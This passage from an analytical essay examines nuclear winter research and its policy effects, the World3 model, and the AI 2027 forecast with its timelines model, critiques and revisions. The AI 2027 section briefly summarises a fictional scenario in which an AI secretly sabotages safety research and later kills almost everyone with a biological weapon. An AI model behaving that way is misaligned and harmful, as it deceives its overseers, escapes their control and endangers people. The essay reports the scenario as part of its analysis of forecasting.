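### Whether results follow employers

Andrew Ross, a doctoral student in history, offered a different explanation for the dispute in an article for the Arms Control Association. Ross argued that scientists at universities and civilian laboratories have generally found that nuclear war would severely disrupt the climate, while those at the weapons laboratories have generally played down the danger. According to Ross, the weapons laboratories have an interest in a strategy that keeps a nuclear first strike possible, and that strategy makes less sense if the smoke from a successful attack would starve the attacker.

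The dispute has had much the same two sides since Sagan and Teller. Ross reports that the weapons laboratories do not collaborate with the university researchers, who learn of the laboratories' work from conferences and publications. According to Hess, affiliation also affected the science directly. The Los Alamos team chose to model an American suburb partly because, as employees of a weapons laboratory, they were reluctant to model a foreign city as a target. The suburb had a low fuel load, which did much to determine their result.

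But the pattern has important exceptions. Livermore's 2020 study found substantial cooling from fires in dense cities, and Robock and colleagues cite it in support of their own studies. In the 1980s, MacCracken at Livermore predicted that temperatures would drop by tens of degrees, and Malone's group at Los Alamos helped discover that smoke rises higher as sunlight heats it. Katherine Lundquist, a Livermore scientist who worked on the 2020 study, served with university researchers on the National Academies committee, which largely avoided favouring either side.

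Ross's evidence about motives is weaker. The main example is a remark by Manvendra Dubey of Los Alamos, who told the committee in 2023 that scientists should be "very even handed" because the subject affects national security. Ross takes this as a preference for moderate estimates over severe ones, but it could also have been an ordinary request for balance. Several of the university scientists campaign for disarmament, and Ross accepts that neither side was politically neutral.

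The choice of fuel load explains the differing results better than the researchers' employer does, because changing the fuel load reversed the result within a single laboratory. Affiliation may still help explain why a group chose a particular fuel load, and why no one has funded the survey that would remove the need to choose one.

### New work in 2026

University scientists now place the gap in knowledge in much the same place as their critics do. In August 2026 Robock and colleagues drew a red box around one part of the Academies' diagram, the behaviour of fuel and fire in bombed cities, and called it a key unknown. Yet they also wrote that the question is "no longer whether" nuclear war could have severe environmental effects. That is fair for a war that puts 150 Tg of soot into the stratosphere, but for a war of 100 small bombs it assumes an answer to the unknown they identified.

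Toon listed similar gaps for the Drell Lecture at Stanford in October. Satellites can now measure the types and volumes of buildings worldwide, which would improve the fuel estimates, and aircraft have collected new data on wildfire smoke. But measurements of smoke from burning buildings are "now non-existent", according to CISAC's notice of the lecture, and no US federal agency has started a research programme. Toon thought environmental change and social breakdown could kill ten times the hundreds of millions killed by the explosions, but he also called these deaths difficult to predict.

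Other researchers have studied the effects on the ozone layer. Soot heats the stratosphere and speeds up the reactions that destroy ozone, so more ultraviolet light reaches the ground. In 2025, Yook and colleagues included chlorine and bromine from burning cities, which raised the estimated loss of the world's ozone after a 5 Tg war from about 20–25% to about 40%. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (Xu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses these results to estimate skin cancer deaths in the United States, China and Russia. It estimates up to 75,000 extra deaths over a century after the 5 Tg war, but up to 17,000 fewer deaths after the 150 Tg war, because thick smoke blocks the ultraviolet light for years.

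The smaller war is worse only in this respect. Xu and colleagues used the population of the year 2000, ignored deaths from the war and from famine, and assumed that people would spend as much time outdoors as before. Those assumptions isolate the effect of ultraviolet light, so the second figure does not mean that a large war would save lives. Even the 75,000 deaths are few compared with the famine estimates. Ultraviolet damage to crops could matter more, but the team did not calculate it.

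The next broad assessment will come from an independent scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war, which the United Nations General Assembly voted to set up in December 2024. According to the Arms Control Association, China was the only nuclear-armed country to vote in favour, and the United States abstained. Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), a collection of papers on how governments might use such findings, appeared in November 2026, while the panel was still at work. The panel's report is due in 2027 and will cover radioactive effects, which the American study left out. Unless someone first measures the fuel in cities and the smoke from burning buildings, the panel will have to choose between the same estimates of soot or report them all.

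## What the two models changed in public policy

The MIT team and the TTAPS scientists wanted governments to act on their results, and supporters have since credited both groups with large effects on policy. The best evidence of this is a document from the time in which an official cites the model as a reason for a decision. A politician's recollection years later is weaker evidence, and a policy change in the same decade as the model's publication is hardly evidence.

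### World3 in Brussels, Paris and Washington

The clearest record of the MIT work's influence is a letter from Sicco Mansholt, a Dutch vice-president of the European Commission. Writing to the Commission's president in February 1972, after seeing an early version of the work, he cited it and proposed that Europe stop aiming for the highest possible national product. He wanted people to consume fewer material goods and industry to make durable, recyclable products.

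World3 had changed his mind, but he never got his programme adopted. He became president of the Commission that March and served for less than a year. The leader of the French Communist Party made the letter public and attacked it, and Raymond Barre, an economist and fellow commissioner, wrote a rebuttal. The European Community agreed on its first environmental programme in 1973, but that programme dealt with pollution and kept economic expansion as a goal.

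The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which advises the governments of rich market economies, had closer ties to the Club of Rome. Alexander King, who ran its science directorate, had co-founded the Club. The MIT team probably helped to put the question of limits to growth on the OECD's agenda. But the OECD's researchers, who carried out their own study of the long-term future between 1976 and 1979, concluded that physical limits need not stop growth in the next half-century.

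In 1977, US President Jimmy Carter ordered a study of the world's population, resources and environment up to the year 2000. The resulting Global 2000 report warned in 1980 that the world would be more crowded and more polluted if trends continued. The team used federal agencies' existing forecasting models, not World3, and found that they were inconsistent with each other. Each agency assumed that its own sector would get the capital, energy and water it needed, whatever the others used. The MIT team had hoped to uncover this kind of problem when they argued for connecting the sectors. Ronald Reagan took office six months after the report came out, and his administration did not take up its follow-up proposals.

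World3 had a more lasting effect on modelling. Several of the seven world models that existed by the late 1970s were replies to it. MacNeil cites a study by Christophe Cassen and Béatrice Cointe which found that technical change gradually became a parameter in global computer models, starting with this dispute. Later modellers therefore routinely addressed the critics' main objection.

### How the book became a byword for failed prophecy

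*The Limits to Growth* sold more than 10 million copies in 30 languages, and MacNeil mentions a Playboy article that apparently reached another eight million readers. Most of these people never saw an equation, and many later "remembered" a prediction that the world would run out of oil by 1992, which the MIT team never made.

The date comes from a table near the front of the book, which World3 did not produce. It lists how long the known reserves of each mineral would last. Oil would last 31 years at the current rate of use, but only 20 years if use grew by 3.9% a year. The formula is:

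years left = ln(growth rate × years left at constant use + 1) / growth rate

If the earth held five times the known reserves, the same formula gives 50 years. The team printed that figure in the next column to show how little time a larger stock adds when use grows exponentially. From the late 1980s, critics added the 20 years to 1972 and announced that the team's prediction had failed. The accusation was false, but a 1992 date was easy to check against the calendar, while the collapse World3 projected was still decades away.

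MacNeil also quotes the writer Kerryn Higgs, who thinks the critics' talk of doomsday was "effective in blunting the impact of the critique of growth". He argues that the Sussex group's faith in technology then passed into innovation policy, because the same research unit went on to help found the academic study of innovation. Some of the group's members did help found that field, but the link to government policy is weaker, because governments had been paying for research in the hope of growth long before the group published its book in 1973.

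Debate about pollution in general continued despite the quarrel over the model. The United Nations held a large conference on the environment in Stockholm in June 1972, and the US Congress passed the Clean Water Act that October. Legislators could act on river pollution without taking a position on forecasts for 2100. Debate suffered on the broader question of whether the total use of materials had to stop growing. People increasingly answered that question by checking the book's predictions against the price of oil. The book looked right after the 1973 embargo and wrong after prices collapsed in the mid-1980s, though neither event revealed much about how much oil was in the ground.

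World3 therefore seems to have distorted the public policy debate more than it clarified it. The best evidence for the opposite view is the Global 2000 team's discovery about the agencies' models, along with the reruns in which Boyd and the Sussex group showed exactly which assumption they rejected. Both made the debate clearer, but few people outside the modelling world noticed. Politicians who wanted to dismiss the whole subject could do so just by citing the false date for oil.

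### Congress and the Pentagon

In his second inaugural address in January 1985, Reagan declared that there were "no limits to growth" when people were free to follow their dreams. Three weeks later he told the New York Times that a nuclear winter was possible. He said scientists were warning that "we would wipe out the earth as we know it", and he recalled a 19th-century volcanic eruption that had brought snow in July. *How fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world, so far* (Robock, Xia and colleagues, 2023) quotes this interview as evidence that he had accepted the theory.

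Congress had held a hearing earlier, in September 1982, after Crutzen and Birks published their paper, and Sagan, other scientists and their critics testified several times in 1984 and 1985, according to Scouras and colleagues. In 1984 Congress passed a law that gave the secretary of defense until March 1985 to report on the science and what it meant for nuclear weapons, arms control and civil defence. This requirement is a documented effect of the research, though only on what officials had to write.

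Defense secretary Caspar Weinberger gave the Reagan administration's answer in the 17-page report *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate* (Weinberger, 1985). He accepted that smoke could cool the earth but said nobody could predict by how much. He wrote that the possibility would "only strengthen the basic imperative" of American policy, which was to prevent nuclear war. He judged deterrence, arms control and the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's planned missile shield, all "fundamentally sound". As reassurance, he added that many existing policies already reduced the danger, although the government had adopted them before anyone was studying it. This also shows that the research had played no part in forming those policies.

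That sentence about preventing nuclear war is still in use. Schiff points out in *Nuclear Winter Update* that the National Academies opened the preface to their 2025 study with it. He objects that it would be just as true if nuclear winter were impossible, which is a fair objection to using it as a conclusion.

Congress was dissatisfied with Weinberger's report and told the Pentagon to write another. Meanwhile Congress's own auditors, the General Accounting Office, reported in *Nuclear Winter* (1986) that the defence officials they contacted knew about the theory but had no plans to act on it. An official who worked for the Joint Chiefs of Staff told the auditors that target planners still counted only the damage from the immediate blast. Civil defence had not changed either. A spokesman for the responsible agency said it "has not gone into the long-range implications", according to the Los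 Angeles Times' *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter*.

The government had its own evidence that the effects of a nuclear winter might be severe, but saw no reason to change its plans. In August 1983, before the public had heard of nuclear winter, scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory calculated in an internal study that continental land could cool by up to 30 °C. Portside's *Investigating the Climate Impacts of Nuclear War* (2024) describes the study, which the government released only recently. The National Security Archive (2022) has published a Pentagon agency's briefing from February 1984 that warned of "atmospheric trauma", and a 1988 study by several agencies that projected severe disruption of food supplies.

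### One result, opposite policies

Martin noted in 1988 that drawing a policy from the theory of nuclear winter requires other assumptions or values, and people with different assumptions used the theory to support almost everything they already believed.

| Who used nuclear winter | To argue for | What they also had to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Sagan | Cutting strategic arsenals by more than 90% | Leaders or machines may one day fail |
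| Weinberger | Missile defence and more accurate weapons | The defences would work, and the Soviet Union would not overwhelm them |
| Soviet spokesmen | American acceptance of Soviet arms proposals | Those proposals would make war less likely |
| The Australian government | Keeping American bases | Australia would suffer wherever the bombs fell |
| Barrie Pittock, an Australian scientist | Ending Australia's nuclear alliance with the United States | The alliance adds to the danger |

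Weinberger wrote that even a simple missile defence might reduce the climatic effects more than any arms cut the Soviet Union was likely to accept soon. The United States was then proposing to limit each side to 5,000 warheads on ballistic missiles, a cut of about a third. A defence that stopped half of all incoming warheads would do better, provided the other side fired the same number. If the other side built twice as many missiles in response, as many warheads would arrive as with no defence. The General Accounting Office reported that some people expected the Soviet Union to build more.

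The proposed limit of 5,000 warheads on each side would have allowed 10,000 in total, five times the top of the range in which Sagan had placed his threshold for a climatic catastrophe. The American negotiators were therefore not trying to make a nuclear winter impossible.

Other strategists reasoned that if the danger came from burning cities, a country could build small, accurate weapons that explode underground and start fewer fires. Such weapons might make a nuclear war less destructive, but they might also make leaders more willing to start one.

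### Self-assured destruction

At the Washington conference in 1983, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader asked Sagan whether a successful first strike would be suicide for the attacker. The organizers had ruled out discussion of policy, so Sagan answered by describing two imaginary countries, Nation A and Nation B. He said that if A made an effective first strike, there was an excellent chance that A had "committed suicide, even if Nation B has not lifted a finger to retaliate". Robock and Toon later named this idea "self-assured destruction", in contrast to the mutual assured destruction behind ordinary deterrence.

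The prospect of nuclear winter adds most to deterrence when the threat of retaliation is weak. Suppose an attacker sees a 90% chance that the victim will retaliate and destroy it, and a 50% chance that smoke from its own attack would ruin it even without retaliation. The smoke raises its total chance of ruin only from 90% to 95%. But in the kind of surprise attack that worried strategists most, the attacker expects to destroy nearly all of the victim's missiles on the ground. If it puts the chance of retaliation at 20%, the smoke raises the total from 20% to 60%.

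The climatic penalty is least certain for that kind of attack, because bombs on remote missile silos might make little smoke. The penalty also deters only a leader who believes in it. Weinberger refused to rely on it because nobody could know what Soviet leaders believed. *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (The Black Vault, December 1984), an American intelligence assessment, likewise concluded that their private views were "not known".

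Self-assured destruction also weakens the threat to retaliate, because a second round of fires would add to the smoke. The General Accounting Office described the possibility that an attacker would stay just below the supposed threshold and gamble that the victim won't risk crossing it. For the same reason, a government that talks openly about nuclear winter may look afraid to use its weapons. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2023) gives this as a largely unspoken reason why American strategy ignores the subject, and adds that a single nuclear state can do only so much to reduce the consequences. According to Vega (2023), the main American statement of nuclear policy from 2022 does not mention climate or the environment, although the defence strategy published with it treats climate change as a major security issue.

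### Whether fear of nuclear winter restrained the arms race

Robock and colleagues make the largest claim for the research, that it "helped to end the nuclear arms race in the 1980s". They argue that Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader from 1985, both accepted the results and then began to cut their arsenals. They also argue that the Soviet Union's collapse cannot have ended the arms race, because the race was over by 1990 and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991.

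Their point about dates is correct, but it rules out only one rival explanation. The Soviet economy was in trouble well before 1991, and Gorbachev wanted to spend less on weapons. In the autumn of 1983, when Americans were hearing about nuclear winter, about 100 million of them also watched *The Day After*, a frightening television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. The Cipher Brief's *Apocalypse Now and Then* repeats the view that the film influenced Reagan's decision to pursue arms control. Sagan talked about nuclear winter in the televised discussion straight after the film, so even people who watched both might struggle to say which had changed their minds.

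The evidence that nuclear winter changed policy is weakest for the American side. The 1987 treaty eliminated the two countries' intermediate-range missiles, which Reagan had first proposed in November 1981, two years before the TTAPS paper. The 1991 treaty on strategic weapons allowed each side 4,900 warheads on ballistic missiles, close to the 5,000 Reagan had proposed in May 1982. If nuclear winter had changed American policy, the government would presumably have asked for deeper cuts after 1983 than before. Reagan's remark to the New York Times shows that he believed a nuclear winter could happen, but he already believed nobody could win a nuclear war.

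The Soviet position had changed by 1987, and here Robock and colleagues have a better case. Gorbachev told a journalist in 2000 that American and Soviet models had shown a nuclear winter would be extremely destructive, and that "the knowledge of that was a great stimulus to us". The physicist Frank von Hippel also says, in a film by Retro Report, that Gorbachev has testified to this. These are recollections from long afterwards, and Gorbachev may have preferred to remember being moved by science rather than by a shortage of money. But Martin had already written in 1988 that Soviet scientists close to Gorbachev seemed to be using nuclear winter to influence the country's disarmament proposals.

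Historians are divided in roughly the same way. Lawrence Badash, who wrote the fullest history of the subject, concluded that nuclear winter did little to shape policy. In a summary of his book published by Zeringue (2009), he says the Reagan administration came to accept that the effect was real but claimed that its own arms build-up would prevent it. Paul Rubinson thinks the theory had more influence. Knoblauch (2014), reviewing Rubinson's work, thinks its most original part concerns the Soviet Union, where the dissident Vladimir Brodsky and a Moscow peace group demonstrated to publicise the theory. The authorities promoted the theory abroad but kept their own citizens poorly informed about it, and they put Brodsky on trial for "aggravated hooliganism".

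Badash and Rubinson disagree less than this suggests, because Rubinson also found that the US Congress largely ignored the theory, though he thinks some Soviet leaders, including Gorbachev, did listen. Knoblauch thinks it may have given Gorbachev further reasons to do what the Soviet economy already required, which seems about right. Scouras and colleagues found "no definitive evidence" that it significantly affected either government's arms cuts, and we can't know what would have happened without the TTAPS paper. The theory plausibly made it easier for Gorbachev to accept large cuts, but the evidence that it influenced US policy is very weak.

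Robock and colleagues also suggest that nuclear-armed countries have not used their weapons because so many people now know of nuclear winter. But no country used them between 1945 and 1983 either, when almost nobody had heard of nuclear winter. As evidence of current awareness, they quote a January 2022 joint statement in which five nuclear powers affirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Reagan had used those words in April 1982, before Crutzen and Birks's paper came out. Robock and colleagues concede that they don't know how to measure their influence.

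### The treaty to ban nuclear weapons

The research had a clearer effect on countries without nuclear weapons. A nuclear winter would harm them even if no bomb fell on their territory, so their governments had a direct stake in the subject. In 1988 a United Nations expert group reported that a major nuclear war would carry a high risk of disrupting the environment worldwide. The end of the Cold War soon drew attention elsewhere, but campaigners returned to the argument after the new studies of small nuclear wars.

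Norway, Mexico and Austria held conferences on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons in 2013 and 2014, each with diplomats from more than 100 countries. Scientists presented the results on climate and crops at all three. According to Robock and colleagues, many of the diplomats first learned there what a distant war could do to their own countries. Robock spoke again at the United Nations in June 2017, during negotiations on a treaty to ban nuclear weapons, and 122 countries voted for the treaty ten days later. Its preamble mentions consequences that cross national borders and threaten food security.

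This is much better evidence than exists for the 1980s, because the scientists attended the meetings and their subject appears in the treaty's text. It still doesn't show how much they contributed. Survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki spoke at the same meetings, the Red Cross campaigned for a ban, and many of these governments had been demanding disarmament for decades. The description of the diplomats' reaction also comes from the scientists. None of the nine nuclear-armed countries has joined the treaty, so it has not removed any of the weapons that could cause a nuclear winter.

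The General Assembly divided the same way when it voted on the new scientific panel in December 2024. Russia, France and Britain voted against studying the question, according to Schiff, while 144 countries voted in favour.

### How the money followed the politics

The Pentagon spent $400,000 on nuclear winter research in the 1983 budget year and $1.1 million in 1984. All agencies together spent $3.5 million in 1985 and $5.5 million in 1986, when public interest was near its height. The committee that drafted the government's research plan had offered options of up to $14 million for 1986. The White House science office, which ran the programme, asked the General Accounting Office to leave these options out of its report, but the GAO included them.

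Under the lower budget, the government paid mainly for better calculations of what smoke would do, and spent much less on finding out how much smoke there would be, which was the most important unknown. At the 1985 level of spending, the draft plan gave $1.05 million to global climate modelling and $150,000 to field studies of fires. Measuring the smoke from one large fire cost between $400,000 and $1 million. The most expensive option would have added $2.5 million for field studies, enough to measure between two and six large fires. The extra money might not have settled the dispute, because some scientists doubted that forest fires could teach them much about burning cities.

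Funding for nuclear winter research then ran out as the Cold War ended. When research resumed in 2007, it relied on American science grants that were not specifically for nuclear winter. Robock and colleagues say they could not get funding from the US departments of energy, defense or homeland security, and that the usual science agencies did not want to consider nuclear winter proposals. In 2017, a programme manager at Open Philanthropy, a large American foundation, called Robock for advice about climate engineering, and Robock asked whether the foundation would fund work on nuclear winter. It did so for three years, then renewed the grant for three more, and the team had published 18 papers by 2023.

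In the 1980s, the Pentagon helped pay for research whose results it found inconvenient. More recent funding has come mostly from groups that favour disarmament or, for the weapons laboratories, from the agency that maintains the American arsenal. Funding from either source doesn't prove that the results are biased, but it makes them easier for opponents to dismiss.

Nuclear winter research clarified the debate more than it distorted it, though it changed few decisions. Before 1982, official studies of nuclear war had almost entirely overlooked smoke. Within three years, the Pentagon had to discuss smoke in public, countries that would not be fighting in such a war had a new reason to join the debate, and the scientists had traced most of their disagreement to quantities that researchers could at least try to measure. The best evidence against this view is Sagan's threshold, which advocates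 of disarmament used to set targets for arsenal cuts and strategists used to imagine attacks that would stop just short of it. But other scientists had publicly challenged the threshold by 1986, and the case for worrying about smoke did not depend on it.

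## The AI 2027 forecasting model and its revisions

The AI 2027 forecast was much quicker to check than World3, whose supporters waited decades for its collapse dates to arrive, or nuclear winter models, which nobody can test at full scale. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described, month by month, how AI might overtake human researchers within about two years. The team, the AI Futures Project, also published a small computer model of when this would happen. By November 2026 they had moved their dates later twice and earlier three times.

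### A story with a date

The story follows an imaginary American company, OpenBrain. Until the end of 2026, its AI systems mostly get better at programming and begin to speed up the company's own research. In early 2027 they take over nearly all the coding, and China steals a copy of the best one. Within about a year, AI systems that improve themselves reach superintelligence, becoming much better than the best humans at every intellectual task. Staff find signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In the "race" ending, the company carries on, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company takes a few extra months and builds a system that turns out to be safe. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author, said the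 team had tried to write a good ending in which a few months were not enough, but could not make it realistic.

Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that their goal was "predictive accuracy", so AI 2027 was a forecast as well as a scenario. They thought 2027 was the most likely single year, but their medians, the dates by which they saw a 50% chance, were later. A forecaster could give 2027 a 15% chance, more than any other year, and still have a median after 2030. For an AI that could do all of a company's coding, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030. The team noted the difference in a footnote from the start and added a plainer note to the front page in November 2025.

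The date did not come from the model either. Lifland told AXRP that drafting began in early 2024, when Kokotajlo's median for AI that could do essentially all human work was 2027. The timelines model came late in the project, when moving the story by a year would have meant a great deal of rewriting, so it served mainly to explain the team's reasoning. It was therefore not independent support for the date, though the graphs and code might lead a reader to assume it was.

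### From fifteen minutes to a superhuman coder

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) starts from a measure that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had introduced a month earlier in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR timed people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI systems. If a system succeeds at half of the tasks that take a person an hour, its 50% time horizon is one hour. Lifland and Jurkovic used a stricter success rate of 80%, at which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of 15 minutes.

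The AI 2027 timelines forecast estimated when AI would become a "superhuman coder". It defined this as AI that would let a company use 5% of its computing power to run 30 AI programmers for every human research engineer, each working 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. Nobody knew what time horizon this would require, meaning how long a task, measured in human working time, the AI would have to be able to complete. Jurkovic's median was a month and a half of work, or about 250 hours. Lifland's was ten years of work, or about 20,000 hours, with a range from one month to 1,200 years. Starting from a time horizon of 15 minutes, AI would reach 250 hours after ten doublings and 20,000 hours after about sixteen.

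According to METR's data, the time horizon had doubled about every 7 months since 2019 but every 3.5 months since the start of 2024. Lifland and Jurkovic settled on a doubling time of 4.5 months. For the shape of the curve, Lifland gave a 45% chance to steady doubling, 45% to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and 10% to one that slows down. Jurkovic's figures were similar.

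On the accelerating curve, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next about 4.1 and the one after that about 3.6. The total is:

months for n doublings = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total never passes 45 months, which is ten times the first doubling period. Infinitely many doublings fit into that time, so the time horizon, counted from March 2025, becomes infinite in December 2028. Anyone who accepts the curve and these numbers must also accept that AI will pass every possible threshold by then. The table shows how much the result depends on the 10% figure.

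| Each doubling, compared with the last | Months to 250 hours | Months to 20,000 hours | Months to an infinite time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes as long | 45 | 73 | Never |
| 5% shorter | 36 | 51 | 90 |
| 10% shorter | 29 | 37 | 45 |
| 15% shorter | 24 | 28 | 30 |

If the time horizon doubles at a steady rate, it reaches Lifland's and Jurkovic's thresholds more than two years apart. If the doublings accelerate, the gap is only eight months, so their large disagreement about what a superhuman coder needs has much less effect on the forecast date. The accelerating forecast still depends on the first doubling time, and their range of 2.5 to 9 months gives dates for an infinite time horizon from April 2027 to September 2032.

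The full model adds about four months for AI to become fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one month because companies have better systems in-house than they release. It also accounts for AI speeding up research. In Lifland's version, AI speeds up research on better algorithms by a factor of about 1.1 at the start and 8.5 by the time the superhuman coder arrives.

With everything in the model included, both forecasters got a median of 2027. Lifland's median was 2030 when he allowed for factors outside the model, and three professional forecasters the team consulted gave 2033.

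### The critique of June 2025 and the replies

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the model and its code, aimed mainly at the accelerating curve. Lifland and Jurkovic had argued that the length of tasks AI could complete had recently been doubling faster, and that, for people, going from one-month to two-month tasks seems a smaller step than going from one day to two. titotal replied that the speed-up rested on few measurements and might be temporary, and that AI might find long projects harder to learn because there are fewer worked examples of them. On the curve, an AI would go from tasks that take a thousand working years to ones that take ten thousand in about five weeks. titotal asked what could cause such a leap, since five weeks is too short for new chips, data or staff to make much difference.

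The authors replied that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have no finite time horizon, so if one is ever built, growth in time horizons must at some point be faster than exponential. They also argued that very long tasks mostly need the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that has them can double its time horizon again fairly easily. These are good reasons to expect faster-than-exponential growth eventually, but they don't show that it had already started at 15 minutes or that 10% is the right figure. Lifland himself guessed that the effect would become substantial only for tasks of weeks to months.

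After the critique, Lifland raised the weight on accelerating growth from 45% to 90% in a later model. But Lifland told AXRP that the difficulty of setting the growth curve's shape was one of the method's two biggest limitations. The new setting was based partly on Lifland's own sense of how hard it is to go from one task length to another.

titotal also pointed out that the 45-month limit is the same wherever the curve starts. If AI in March 2025 could have managed only tasks of 15 nanoseconds, the formula would reach 250 hours just 15 months later than it does from 15 minutes. The authors answered that a lower starting point should go with a slower first doubling, so that doubling again takes 4.5 months once AI reaches 15 minutes. That is a fair correction. With a starting point of one minute, the original formula delays the 250-hour mark by about 5 months, and the corrected one delays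 it by about 23. The result still depends heavily on the 10%, however, and the April model treated that number as certain.

Some of the text did not match the code. The write-up of a second version of the model showed a curve fitted to AI scores on a set of research tasks, but the code used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves. The forecasters said the curve had informed those dates, and they made the text clearer. titotal also ran the formula for AI's help with research backwards to 2022 and found research going at about 0.6 times its unassisted speed, which would mean that early AI tools had slowed it down. The forecasters traced this to a coding error. They had meant research to go 1.87 times as fast as without AI at the halfway point to the superhuman coder, but the code made it 3.06 times as fast. Fixing the error moved the median date nine months later.

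The most visible mistake was in a graph that the team put on the website and shared on social media. The curve did not come from the model, and the graph's caption gave 15% per doubling instead of 10%. The team later found that they had also drawn the curve wrongly, so that it rose too fast in 2025. They apologised, but thought titotal was overstating the problem, because the error had made new results look less favourable to their forecast than they were.

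The authors paid titotal and another critic $500 each. Together, the corrections and improvements moved the median forecast for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029 with Lifland's settings, and cut the chance of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%.

titotal's broader conclusion was that people should not base life decisions on a model with so little support. The authors replied that nobody can avoid assuming something about the future of AI. Someone who starts law school, for example, is betting that the profession will still need lawyers in a few years. The alternative to a model is unaided intuition, they argued, and they preferred to use both. Meadows and colleagues had defended World3 in much the same way. It is a good reason to build a model, and it worked here, since nobody could have found a nine-month coding error in a hunch. It is a weaker defence of the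 results, because the 10% was itself largely intuition. titotal also drew six curves that arguably fitted METR's data, with superhuman coders arriving anywhere from within a year to never. As with World3, a good fit could not show which structure was right.

### Later dates, then earlier ones

The table gives each author's median, except in the last row, where both simply expected the milestone in 2027.

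| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Full coding automation | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Full coding automation | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Full coding automation | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Full coding automation means that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The team's December 2025 forecasts put it roughly three to five years after March 2027, when the AI in the story reaches a similar point. The team had built a new model in which the time horizon depends on the computing power and quality of algorithms used in training, rather than on the date. Lifland told AXRP that spending on chips and the number of researchers hired cannot keep growing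 at their recent rates, so progress will slow unless AI automates research first. The new model still relied on the disputed curve, and one reader who switched off the acceleration got 2042 for full coding automation.

In February 2026 the team compared the story's first nine months with what had happened. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later revised to about 75%. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming, they had predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, but the best system scored 74.5%. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion they had predicted.

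The misdrawn graph affected this grading. METR's 80% time horizon had grown 1.04 times as fast as in a typical April model run that matched the story, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on the graph. The forecast was therefore about right by the first comparison and roughly 50% too fast by the second.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecast dates earlier. New AI systems had kept to the faster trend, so Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their estimates of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months respectively. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon needed for full coding automation from three years to one, after being impressed by one new system, Claude Opus 4.6. With a doubling time of four months, that judgement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

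By August the team were looking for another method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that their use of time horizons had "huge weaknesses", partly because nobody knew what time horizon full automation required. They preferred to extrapolate "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the extra speed was doubling every five months, and that full automation would correspond to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, the extra speed (uplift minus one) has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts full automation in May 2028.

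This calculation is easier to argue about, and it contains no built-in infinity. But its starting value is also uncertain. A METR study had found uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low, while Anthropic's employees put their own at 4. Starting from 1.04 moves the date to spring 2030, and starting from 4 moves it to September 2027. The team was somewhat encouraged that time horizons, uplift and a third method based on revenue gave similar dates. But the same three people had chosen the inputs for all three methods, so the agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be.

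### The speed-up that the model had almost ruled out

In November 2026, the team received evidence sooner than they had expected. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The staff estimated that Anthropic's systems were improving about twice as fast as before, and that AI's help accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025.

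In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted these figures into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI (2 to the power of 0.8 is about 1.7). By this measure, the world was five months ahead of the AI 2027 story, although in August the team had judged overall progress to be only 70 to 90% as fast as in the story. In Kokotajlo's version of the model, the team's most aggressive, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance.

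All the authors now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. This milestone is harder to reach than the coding one. It is met when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of reaching this milestone before 2029 at 50%.

Most of their simple extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. They also went back to the old model and kept only the runs that showed a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026, which gave a median date of February 2027. This second method is doubtful because the old model had given so little chance to what happened. Either something unlikely occurred or the model is wrong, and the team thought it was wrong but could not say with confidence why. The few runs that matched in November may have done so for the wrong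 reasons, so they could still be wrong about 2027. The team sensibly did not rely on them alone.

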